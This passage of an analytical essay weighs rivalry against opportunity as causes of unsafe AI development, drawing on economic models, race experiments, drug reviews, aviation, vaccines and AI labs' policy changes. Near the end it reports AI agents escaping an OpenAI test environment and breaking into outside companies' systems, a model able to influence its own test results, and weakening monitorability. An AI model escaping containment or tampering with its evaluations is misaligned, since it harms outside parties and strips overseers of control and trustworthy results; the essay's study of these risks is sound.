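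Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. They prove that the more advanced firm then always ends up between their two benchmarks, the lower point where the monopolist would stop and the higher point where a firm that treats its rival's position as fixed would stop.

Rivals stop at or before the upper point because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. They continue at least to the lower point because the last firm still developing has at least as much to gain from progress as a monopolist would.

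Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Two firms share a market of fixed size. A firm that has spent a months on development, against its rival's b months, gets this share of the profits:

e^(0.2a) / (e^(0.2a) + e^(0.2b))

The hazard is 1 percent a month after one month of development, 2 percent after two, and so on. When the firms are level, each has half the market, and a little more progress raises a firm's share at a rate of 10 percent a month. The upper point is therefore at 10 months, when the hazard is also 10 percent a month. The chance of disaster by then is about 39 percent.

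For the monopolist, the gain from progress shrinks as it wins more of the market. The gain equals the hazard after about 5.2 months, when the firm has 74 percent of the market. The chance of disaster by that point is about 13 percent, a third as high.

The word "monopolist" is a little misleading in this example. Fudenberg and Koh use it for a firm whose rival never moves past its starting point, but whose customers the firm can still take. A firm with no rival at all would already have the whole market. It would gain nothing from progress and never start, so rivalry would be the only source of danger.

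That changes if progress makes the whole market more valuable. The next table adds this opportunity motive to the same illustration. Each cell gives the stopping point and the chance of disaster before reaching it.

| Growth of the market from progress | Sensitivity of market share | Firm truly alone | Rival stuck at the start | Rival treated as frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 months, 0% | 5.2 months, 13% | 10 months, 39% |
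| 5% a month | 0.2 | 5 months, 12% | 8.2 months, 29% | 15 months, 68% |
| 20% a month | 0.02 | 20 months, 86% | 20.8 months, 88% | 21 months, 89% |

In the bottom row, customers care little about which firm is ahead, but progress is extremely profitable. Rivalry adds at most 3 percentage points to the 86 percent danger that a lone firm already creates. The lone firm accepts that danger because it cares only about average profit. If it survives, its profits will be about 55 times as high as at the start, which more than makes up for the risk of losing them.

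Progress driven by opportunity can be much more dangerous than a race, depending on how much there is to gain from progress itself.

### When rivalry adds nothing

The upper and lower points are the same if a rival's progress doesn't affect the percentage gain a firm gets from its own progress. Suppose a firm's progress raises its profits by 10 percent a month, while its rival's progress reduces them by 5 percent a month. The rival harms the firm, but another month of development still raises the firm's profits by 10 percent compared with stopping, however far the rival has got. With the same hazard as before, the firm would stop after 10 months whether or not it had a rival.

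In the market-share example, a rival's progress does change the percentage. The two points are so far apart because a firm with 74 percent of the market has little left to win, but if its rival catches up, it again has half the market to win.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a standard model of competition in which firms choose how much to produce and better technology lowers their costs. In one of their numerical cases, the hazard is constant and the two stopping points are 0.511 and 0.588, which correspond to chances of disaster of about 23 and 25 percent. Rivalry therefore makes very little difference in this case.

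In Fudenberg and Koh's examples with market shares, firms stop together at the upper point when a lead brings a moderate advantage. When a small lead wins most of the market, one firm may give up first, and the other continues for a while but stops before the upper point.

The danger that rivalry adds therefore depends on what customers pay for. If they switch to whichever AI is slightly better, a rival's progress gives a developer a strong reason to continue. If they pay mainly for what an AI can do, the developer would have most of that reason even without the rival. AI companies probably face some of both kinds of demand, and neither model measures how much of each.

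### When nobody sees a rival stop

All the results so far in Fudenberg and Koh's model depend on firms seeing each other stop. If they find out only after a delay, stopping becomes less attractive, because the firm that stops loses profits to its rival, and the danger continues, until the rival notices and stops as well.

Fudenberg and Koh study a case where rivalry makes a difference only if firms are slow to notice each other stopping. A firm's progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent per period, its rival's progress lowers them at 25 percent, and firms discount the future at 10 percent. A disaster arrives after one period on average. If each firm could see the other stop, both would stop at once. If noticing takes more than 15 periods on average, both may race until the disaster happens, because neither gains by stopping alone.

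That would happen here only if detection took 15 times as long as the disaster itself. But shorter delays also push firms past the upper point, because each would like the other to stop first so that it can keep developing until it finds out. Once detection is fast enough, both firms stop in every equilibrium, and their average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

Mistrust can do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be unwilling to stop under any circumstances. In the same example, with an average delay of two periods, both firms race to disaster if each sees less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 17 percent, two firms that are willing to stop become less likely to race forever as trust grows.

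Faster detection doesn't always help firms stop. If the chance that a rival is willing to stop is about 8 percent, firms can stop together when the average detection delay is longer than 2.3 periods or shorter than about 0.6. Between those delays, they always race, because news arrives quickly enough that each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped, but too slowly to make stopping first worthwhile.

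A lone developer has none of these problems, because it knows whether it has stopped and doesn't need to trust anyone else to stop.

### What a lone developer leaves out

Even so, a lone developer would usually go faster than the public would want. In a disaster, firms lose only their future profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and their businesses and the prize in Gan's. Neither model includes what everyone else would lose, so even Gan's common rule is only what is best for the companies.

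*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, makes the same assumption about profits. It notes that if firms took some of society's losses into account, slowing down would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer cases in which both firms always race.

A firm with no rivals can continue for much longer than is best for everyone. Take the firm whose profits rise by 10 percent a month and which stops after 10 months, at a 39 percent risk of disaster. Suppose everyone else together has nine times as much at stake as the firm, but progress improves their lives by only 1 percent a month. If everyone's gains and losses are counted, the firm should stop after about two months, when the risk is about 2 percent. It continues for another eight because it receives most of the gain from progress but bears only a tenth of the loss from disaster.

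The public could want the developer to go faster if outsiders had proportionally more to gain than the developer did, as they might if AI would soon cure most diseases. In Bostrom's calculation, about 2.5 percent of people die in each year of waiting, or 0.21 percent a month. A public that cared only about people alive today, and expected superintelligence to save them, would want to delay until another month of waiting lowered the hazard by less than about 0.21 percent. Gan's lone developer stops delaying close to that point, at 0.25 percent.

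But it is close only because Gan gives that developer so little reason to hurry. If forgone revenue reduced its expected gains by 2.75 percent for each month of delay, the developer would refuse to wait another month even if waiting lowered the hazard by 13 times as much as the public would require to accept the delay. People who also care about future generations would want the developer to wait even longer.

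## What do experiments and other fields show about rivals and deadlines?

People race in laboratory games and in science, and they sometimes hurry without a rival. These cases suggest that rivals make people less careful, and that a deadline alone can do the same. But a few projects have been very fast without giving up safety.

### A race between two players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes the experiment that most resembles AI development. Strangers were paired online for a game in which each played a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 more units of play money that round than Safe, whatever the other player did.

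The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so the average length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got half each. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all the money earned in the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of this, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, choosing Unsafe in half the rounds made the chance 30 percent.

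The table shows a player's expected earnings over nine rounds under these rules, and how often the real players chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice, rival always Safe | Real Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Two players who always choose Safe tie and split the prize. A single Unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. The temptation to choose Unsafe is almost as strong at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 10 percent. But if both players always choose Unsafe, they do much worse than if both had always chosen Safe, except in the 10 percent group.

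Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' general willingness to gamble would predict their choices. Neither prediction held among the 338 participants in the main analysis. Players did choose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later.

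The study's title comes from patterns the researchers found afterwards. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Players may therefore react to their rivals less than the larger figure suggests.

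The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was statistically significant only when the analysis also controlled for the player's first choice in the game. Players who had just chosen Unsafe showed no such pattern and, if anything, took slightly more risk when ahead.

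Fernández Domingos and Han also compared four simple strategies mathematically. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium was for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other's last move, so they would always choose Safe. But the real players facing that risk chose Unsafe more than half the time.

A bigger limitation is that every participant had a rival, so the study can't show whether racing is more dangerous than moving fast alone. In the 60 percent group, a player who was certain to get the prize would gain 1.4 units from one Unsafe choice and lose about 7 on average, so a sensible solo player would have stayed safe. Some people might still have chosen Unsafe, and without a group that played alone, nobody knows how many of the Unsafe choices came from competition.

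### Adding a rival to the same task

An earlier experiment did include people with no rival. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), 260 students saw a series of grids, each with 25 black tiles that hid either yellow or blue. They had to guess which colour was more common, and could first uncover tiles, at most one per second. A correct guess earned a point, worth 15 cents, and a wrong one lost a point.

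Some students played alone for 20 minutes and had a reason to hurry, because quick guesses let them reach more grids and earn more money. Others worked through the same grids as an earlier student, and scored nothing on a grid if that student had guessed it correctly in less time. This second group couldn't earn more by reaching extra grids, so their main reason to hurry was to beat the earlier student.

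This experiment comes close to directly comparing opportunity with racing, and racing produced more haste. Students with a rival uncovered fewer tiles and guessed wrong more often than those without one. Tiokhin and Derex had decided in advance to treat the reduction in tiles uncovered as confirmed only if its whole plausible range exceeded about 1.2 tiles.

Competition might also make people work harder, which could make up for some of the haste. To test this, Tiokhin and Derex made some of the students solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile. They found no clear evidence that students with a rival solved the problems faster, but the result was too uncertain to rule out an effect.

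The students played for a bonus of at most $10, against a recording of somebody else's game. In the version without arithmetic, they could guess sooner only by uncovering fewer tiles, so being faster meant being less careful. The experiment therefore shows that a rival can make people hurry more than opportunity does, but not that people with a rival are less careful than people who move equally fast without one.

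### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing crystals and studying them with X-rays. They deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures such as how fine the detail is. Teams often work in secret, and the first to publish gets more of the credit.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) draws on 20,434 of these structures to study how competition affects quality. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand, such as which organism it came from, to predict how often other papers would cite the result. They called this prediction the project's potential.

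They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were about 60 percent more likely to end up in a race with another team. Scientists finished these projects about two and a half months sooner, and the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The quality gap also appeared among projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing important proteins can't fully explain it.

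A protein's potential is a kind of opportunity, since an important protein is worth understanding no matter who solves its structure. In this field, opportunity attracts rivals, and the fear of being beaten then seems to lower the quality of the work. Something similar could happen in AI, where a lone developer that found a very profitable next step might soon attract rivals.

Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of each protein, since important proteins might just be harder to solve well. This reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which try to map a wide variety of proteins and care less about being first. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other teams.

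Both kinds of team produced work of similar quality on the least important proteins. Quality fell by about 0.26 standard deviations from low-potential to high-potential projects in the structural genomics groups, and by about 0.65 in the other teams. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition. The structural genomics groups spent slightly longer on important proteins than on unimportant ones, while the other teams spent less time on the important ones.

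The less competitive groups were faster overall, by more than a year on average, partly because they rarely stopped to write papers. They also had more people on each structure and tended to work on simpler proteins. None of this involves rushing the science, so it supports the idea that speed can come from more resources or a shorter process without lowering quality.

However, when Hill and Stein compared the quality of structures that were and weren't actually part of a race, adjusting for complexity and year, they found almost no difference. They argue that actual races are a poor measure of pressure, because scientists respond to the threat of a rival and often don't know whether one exists.

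To test the effect of that threat directly, they ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine a project that another team was very probably working on too, and others to imagine one that probably had no rival. Scientists with an imagined rival expected to finish in 11 months, and those without one in 17. Those with a rival also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six checks. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, competition shortened projects in every field and reduced the planned checks in almost all of them.

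With a rival, scientists planned to spend about a third less time but to run nearly the same checks. Perhaps they can save most of that time by working harder or putting other projects aside. They may also be reluctant to admit which checks they would skip.

Scientists hurry even though losing a race is rarely a disaster. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that a team that lost was only 2.6 percent less likely to publish its work, though winners received more attention.

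Scientists also recovered most of the lost quality later by solving the same proteins again. But they usually had to start with new experiments, at about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

### Deadlines with nobody to beat

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no domestic competitor in approving medicines. In 1992, Congress gave it target dates for reviewing new drugs. The agency had 12 months for most drugs, later reduced to 10, and 6 for the most urgent. Drug companies paid fees so that it could hire more reviewers.

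*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals began to bunch up just before the agency's review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at any other time. Their odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 4.4 times as high.

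Safety withdrawals are rare, so these figures are very uncertain. The plausible range for the 5.5 is 1.3 to 27.8. Difficult applications may also take longer to review and so pile up near the deadline. But the most difficult ones should be those still undecided when the deadline passed, and these were in the comparison group.

FDA staff disputed the data, writing to the journal that Carpenter and colleagues had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter and colleagues stood by their conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The evidence is suggestive, but so few drugs were withdrawn that the disagreement over classification matters a lot.

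A deadline also contributed to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing.

NASA wasn't racing anyone at the time, and Russia, its old rival, was helping it build the International Space Station. But NASA had promised to deliver Node 2, a connecting module, to the station by early 2004, partly to show the government that it could keep to a schedule and a budget. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described "intense schedule pressure driven by an artificial requirement" to meet that date.

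Foam had also hit part of the shuttle *Atlantis* during a launch in October 2002, and NASA kept flying. The board found that the countdown to Node 2 may have begun to influence managers' decisions, including their decision about the *Atlantis* strike. During *Columbia*'s last flight, managers worried about how the new foam strike might affect the launch schedule.

The board was careful to say "may", and it found other causes too. Politics, tight budgets and complacent managers contributed, according to Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003). Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* reports that NASA didn't fully understand why foam came off on almost every flight, and had no proven way to inspect the foam once it was on the tank. Shuttles had been flying since 1981, so NASA had had more than twenty years to learn. A later deadline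 would have helped only if NASA had used the time to study the foam.

Managers may also fail to notice the pressure they create. Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia accident board, said every manager denied there was any schedule pressure, while the workers all said there was a lot (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). If AI companies are similar, their employees may describe this pressure more accurately than their executives do.

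These cases are evidence that people can cut safety for reasons other than rivalry. But deadlines and opportunities create different pressures. A company that hurries because an advance is valuable loses a little more with each month of delay, so it can test for another month without losing much. An organisation with a deadline may lose a lot by being one day late. An AI developer with no rivals could face either situation, depending, for example, on whether it had promised its investors a product by a certain date.

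### Competition in aviation

Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, but flying has become very safe. Higgins writes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that the risk of dying on a US airline was almost zero over the past five years.

The political scientist Will Hunt studied the aviation industry through interviews and an analysis of how it was adopting automation. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that Hunt found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety. The industry was moving slowly and starting with less dangerous uses, such as planning routes and predicting when parts would need repair. Military aviation was even more cautious than commercial aviation, although armed forces have rivals too.

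The summary gives several reasons. Regulators demand very high standards before an aircraft can fly, and approval takes a long time. A crash is also ruinously expensive for the companies responsible. It can scare travellers away from the whole industry, so even a competitor's accident is bad for business.

Companies therefore share information about their mistakes and discourage one another from competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it. Unlike a developer in a race, who would normally be pleased to see a rival fail, an airline has a reason to help prevent its rivals' crashes.

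Strict standards can speed up progress, because companies hesitate to sell new automated systems when they don't know what regulators will accept. In an article for *Fortune*, Hunt (2020) argued that without good regulation, uses of AI such as affordable urban air travel could remain technically feasible "but always a few years away". This is a useful objection to models which assume that any added safety slows a developer down.

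Boeing's 737 MAX shows that, despite these protections, rivalry can weaken safety in one of the world's most careful industries when outside checks are weak. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee concluded in September 2020 that great financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model had led Boeing to try to cut costs and keep to the schedule. The regulator had also delegated much of the safety approval to Boeing employees.

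Gupta cites the fines, lost contracts and damaged reputation that Boeing suffered after the crashes as reasons for other companies to be careful. But Boeing's managers must have known that a crash would be expensive, and that knowledge didn't prevent the accidents.

### Vaccines in a hurry

In 2020, several companies and countries were competing to produce the first Covid-19 vaccine. They would have had a strong reason to hurry even without rivals, because thousands of people were dying every day.

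Vaccine development is usually slow partly because each step is expensive, so a company finishes one trial before paying for the next and expands production only when it knows the vaccine works. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, paid companies to overlap these steps, with factories making doses while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would have paid for doses nobody could use.

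The main trials remained large. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and Moderna about 30,000. In October 2020, the FDA told companies it wanted at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half the participants. It authorised both vaccines that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

The way the programme paid companies probably reduced the pressure to cut corners. The government backed six vaccines before it knew which would work, so a company could come second and still sell a lot of doses. In September 2020, the heads of nine competing drug companies also publicly promised to seek approval only after a large trial had shown their vaccine was safe and effective.

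Haste still caused mistakes. AstraZeneca accidentally gave some people in a trial half a dose instead of a full one. Hill and Stein say extreme time pressure probably caused this error, which made scientists less confident in the results. A mix-up at a Baltimore factory ruined up to 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in early 2021, but inspectors caught it before any of those doses reached the public. The American programme was safe because people kept checking the work, which was sometimes sloppy.

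By contrast, Russia approved its Covid-19 vaccine on 11 August 2020, after trials on 76 people and before its large trial had begun. Officials named it Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite that reached space before any American one, so national prestige was clearly part of the motive.

If a side effect happens to 4 percent of people, the chance that none of the 76 people in Russia's trial would get it is 0.96 to the power of 76, or about 4 percent. So a trial that small could quite easily miss a side effect that harmed one person in 30. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial, so that trial was very likely to reveal any side effect that affected more than one person in 7,000.

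Russia's gamble seems to have worked. In February 2021, *The Lancet* published results from about 20,000 participants in the large trial, which put the vaccine's effectiveness at 91.6 percent, though some scientists questioned the data. But nobody knew how the trial would turn out when Russia approved the vaccine. Approving the vaccine early also saved little time in showing that it worked, since that required a large trial, as it did everywhere else.

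Even the American trials couldn't detect the rarest harms. In April 2021, US health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of a dangerous kind of blood clot among almost seven million recipients. They could find such a rare problem only after the vaccine's release, when they could still stop its use.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers could copy part of the vaccine programme. A company can hire outside testers, strengthen its security and set aside computing power for safety work before it knows whether its next model will be any good. Preparing early would save time without shortening any tests, though the company would waste some money if the model was disappointing.

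But money couldn't shorten the vaccine programme's two months of follow-up, and some AI safety work takes time too. Vaccine trials also had a clear measure of success, since scientists could count how many people became ill with and without the vaccine. AI safety research often has no such measure, which would be a problem even for a developer with plenty of time and no rivals.

Aviation suggests that AI developers should share information about accidents and near misses. AI systems already fail in small ways often enough for this to be useful. But flying became safe as investigators learned from one crash after another, and Higgins estimates that about 185,000 people have died in civilian aviation accidents since powered flight began. Developers can't rely on learning this way if the first serious AI accident could leave no chance to correct the mistake.

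Rivalry may also be more harmful in AI than in most of these cases. In the race game, the winner could lose only their own money, but an AI disaster would mostly hurt outsiders. An AI developer may have far more to gain from winning than a £2 prize or the credit for a protein structure. Both differences give a developer more reason to take risks, though nobody can tell from these studies how much more.

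On the other hand, the players in the race game were anonymous and couldn't make agreements. AI developers know who their main rivals are and can make public commitments, as the vaccine companies did. But the vaccine companies would have known if a rival broke its promise by applying for approval without a large trial, whereas an AI developer can cut its safety work without anyone outside the company noticing.

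## What has led AI developers to shorten or weaken safety work?

Outsiders learn about safety work at AI companies mainly from leaks and from documents the companies choose to publish. In 2025 and 2026, these sources showed that developers had shortened tests and weakened promises, but also that some had slowed down or given up some capability while their rivals carried on. Rivalry explains some of these decisions much better than others.

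### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (summarized in Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). OpenAI had allowed six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023, but testers of newer models sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with making biological weapons, and one tester said this was a time for more caution.

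Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM both link the cuts in testing time to racing, and the timing is consistent with that explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4 a week before Google opened its first competing chatbot to the public. By 2025, OpenAI had several close competitors.

OpenAI's own explanation was technical. Four days after the newspaper's story, it published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), new rules for measuring and controlling dangerous capabilities, and a spokesperson pointed to them when asked about the story. The *Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let OpenAI release better models more often and with less training. The company therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up, with experts periodically checking that the tests measured the right things.

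OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six systems, all released between May 2024 and February 2025, whose safety findings the company had already published. Testing each for six months, one after another, would have taken three years.

Without rivals, OpenAI would still have had the new reasoning methods and little reason to spend six months testing every small upgrade. But it could have saved up several upgrades and tested them together twice a year, because its customers would have had no competitor to switch to. So opportunity can explain why a typical test became much shorter than six months, but rivalry probably better explains why testers were given less than a week.

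Developers have also released some models before, or without, publishing safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental. It published the model card, a short document about the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a model card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August.

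These late reports are weak evidence of racing. A company can finish its tests and still be slow to write them up. A developer with no competitors might publish even less, since nobody could compare it with a more open company.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI writes in its framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause would make no sense without rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to it.

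Under the clause, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done. It can then relax its safeguards only if it judges that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain "more protective than the other AI developer".

The clause is about marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what already exists. Suppose a rival's unguarded model would help 100 people a year who want to make a biological weapon. If OpenAI then dropped its own safeguards, most of those people would gain a second place to ask, and perhaps only two more people would get help. OpenAI could call that a small increase, even though it would have helped about 100 people if it had dropped the same safeguards first.

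If every developer followed this reasoning, they could all weaken their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one. If three developers' safeguards scored 90, 80 and 20 out of 100, the first two could both drop to 21 and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent a fall that large, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

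A careless rival can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements. When the company's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework requires a public announcement when OpenAI lowers its requirements because of a rival, but not when a rival's behaviour changes the outcome of an ordinary decision.

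Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it removed a promise to pause development in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from 2023, required a pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

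Anthropic then concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", though it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. So it weakened the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, much as the structural biologists hurried because another team might be working on the same protein.

Until then, Anthropic had managed to keep its promises on its own. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It later described the cost to the company as reasonable, but doubted that the cost would stay reasonable for the safeguards more capable models would need.

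An appendix to the new policy comes close to answering the counterfactual test. In it, Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its closest competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. It makes no promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind.

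By its own account, Anthropic would be more careful without a rival. But the promise requires little of it while other companies are close. It also stops applying once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it couldn't justify a year of safety work at a company three months ahead.

In a post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that governments had become less interested in AI safety and more interested in growth and competitiveness, and that some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the security needed to keep out the world's most capable state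 hackers as "currently not possible".

A monopolist couldn't have met that security standard either, but it could have kept the old promise by pausing until it could meet the standard, without letting another developer take the lead. Competition makes such a pause look pointless as well as expensive.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited both AI progress and competition in a *Time* interview quoted by PC Gamer. He said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "with the rapid advance of AI" and "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, a board member preferred a flexible policy to one that would stop Anthropic from changing course later. A company with no competitors might want that flexibility too.

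The *Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that this "oversimplifies the situation" but "doesn't seem wrong". This assessment seems fair, because Anthropic had several reasons to want a looser promise, but without competitors it would have had a much weaker excuse for giving up the pause.

### When models outgrow their tests

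Safety testing can get worse even if nobody decides to cut it. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so those tests can no longer show that a model is safe. Passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous either, because answering questions about viruses is much easier than making one. Trials in real laboratories provide better evidence, but Anthropic says they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

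If such a trial takes nine months and the frontier advances 14 index points a year, the tested model is about 10 points behind the newest one by the time the results arrive. The results would be just as out of date for a developer that had no rivals but advanced at the same pace.

A developer may also test less often so that it can test more thoroughly. Anthropic used to reassess its models after every three months of improvements. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, after finding that the shorter one forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over "more comprehensive testing" and better methods. The change weakened the testing if measured by the number of tests, but it may have made the testing better.

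Safety policies also go out of date quickly. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in less than five months. The previous four had together lasted almost two and a half years. Some of the revisions may have been minor, but outsiders have little chance to hold the company to a policy that changes this often.

Developers increasingly rely on AI to run the tests as well. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model to debug the software that tested it, partly because they were short of time. Anthropic recognised that a misaligned model could use this access to influence its own results. A developer without rivals would probably use AI for this work too, because AI is good at it, but it would have less reason to be short of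 time unless it had set itself a deadline for some other reason.

OpenAI's framework treats speed as dangerous in its own right. One of its "Critical" thresholds is reached when AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI writes that new risks might then appear too quickly for its current oversight to find and reduce them. A developer that reaches the threshold must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whether it was racing rivals or pursuing an opportunity.

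More capable models can also be harder to oversee. In December 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his colleagues also expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

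This can happen without anyone neglecting safety work. A lone developer would probably face the same problem once its models became equally capable, but if it took twice as long to get there, it would have twice as long to find other ways of overseeing them. Rivalry could make the problem worse if a developer had to choose between an easily monitored model and a slightly more capable one.

### Slowing down alone

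The swarm of AI agents that alarmed Amodei had escaped from an OpenAI test environment in July 2026 and broken into the systems of outside companies. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

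OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The company had also extended its monitoring, which now used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

At the same time, OpenAI was slowing the release of another model, Astra, because it had found early signs that the model might have reached the framework's Critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing the release of one of its own models because of such a risk.

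In August, OpenAI announced a limited slowdown while its rivals carried on, so competition did not control the decision. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The "Pacing the Frontier" petition had recently argued that competition put any company that slowed down alone at too great a disadvantage. Axios also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the petition's wording.

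OpenAI gave up only a little by pausing, though. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune (2026). Even if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for two weeks, it would have lost only about half an index point at the industry's recent pace. Fudenberg and Koh's firms sacrifice much more because they stop for good, so we can't infer from the pause whether OpenAI would give up its place at the frontier.

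OpenAI's handling of Astra was also milder than its framework might suggest. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company continued some of Astra's training under stricter controls and started rewriting the framework. It could reply that it had only preliminary evidence about Astra's abilities, but a rule that applies only once the company is certain gives it a lot of room to continue development.

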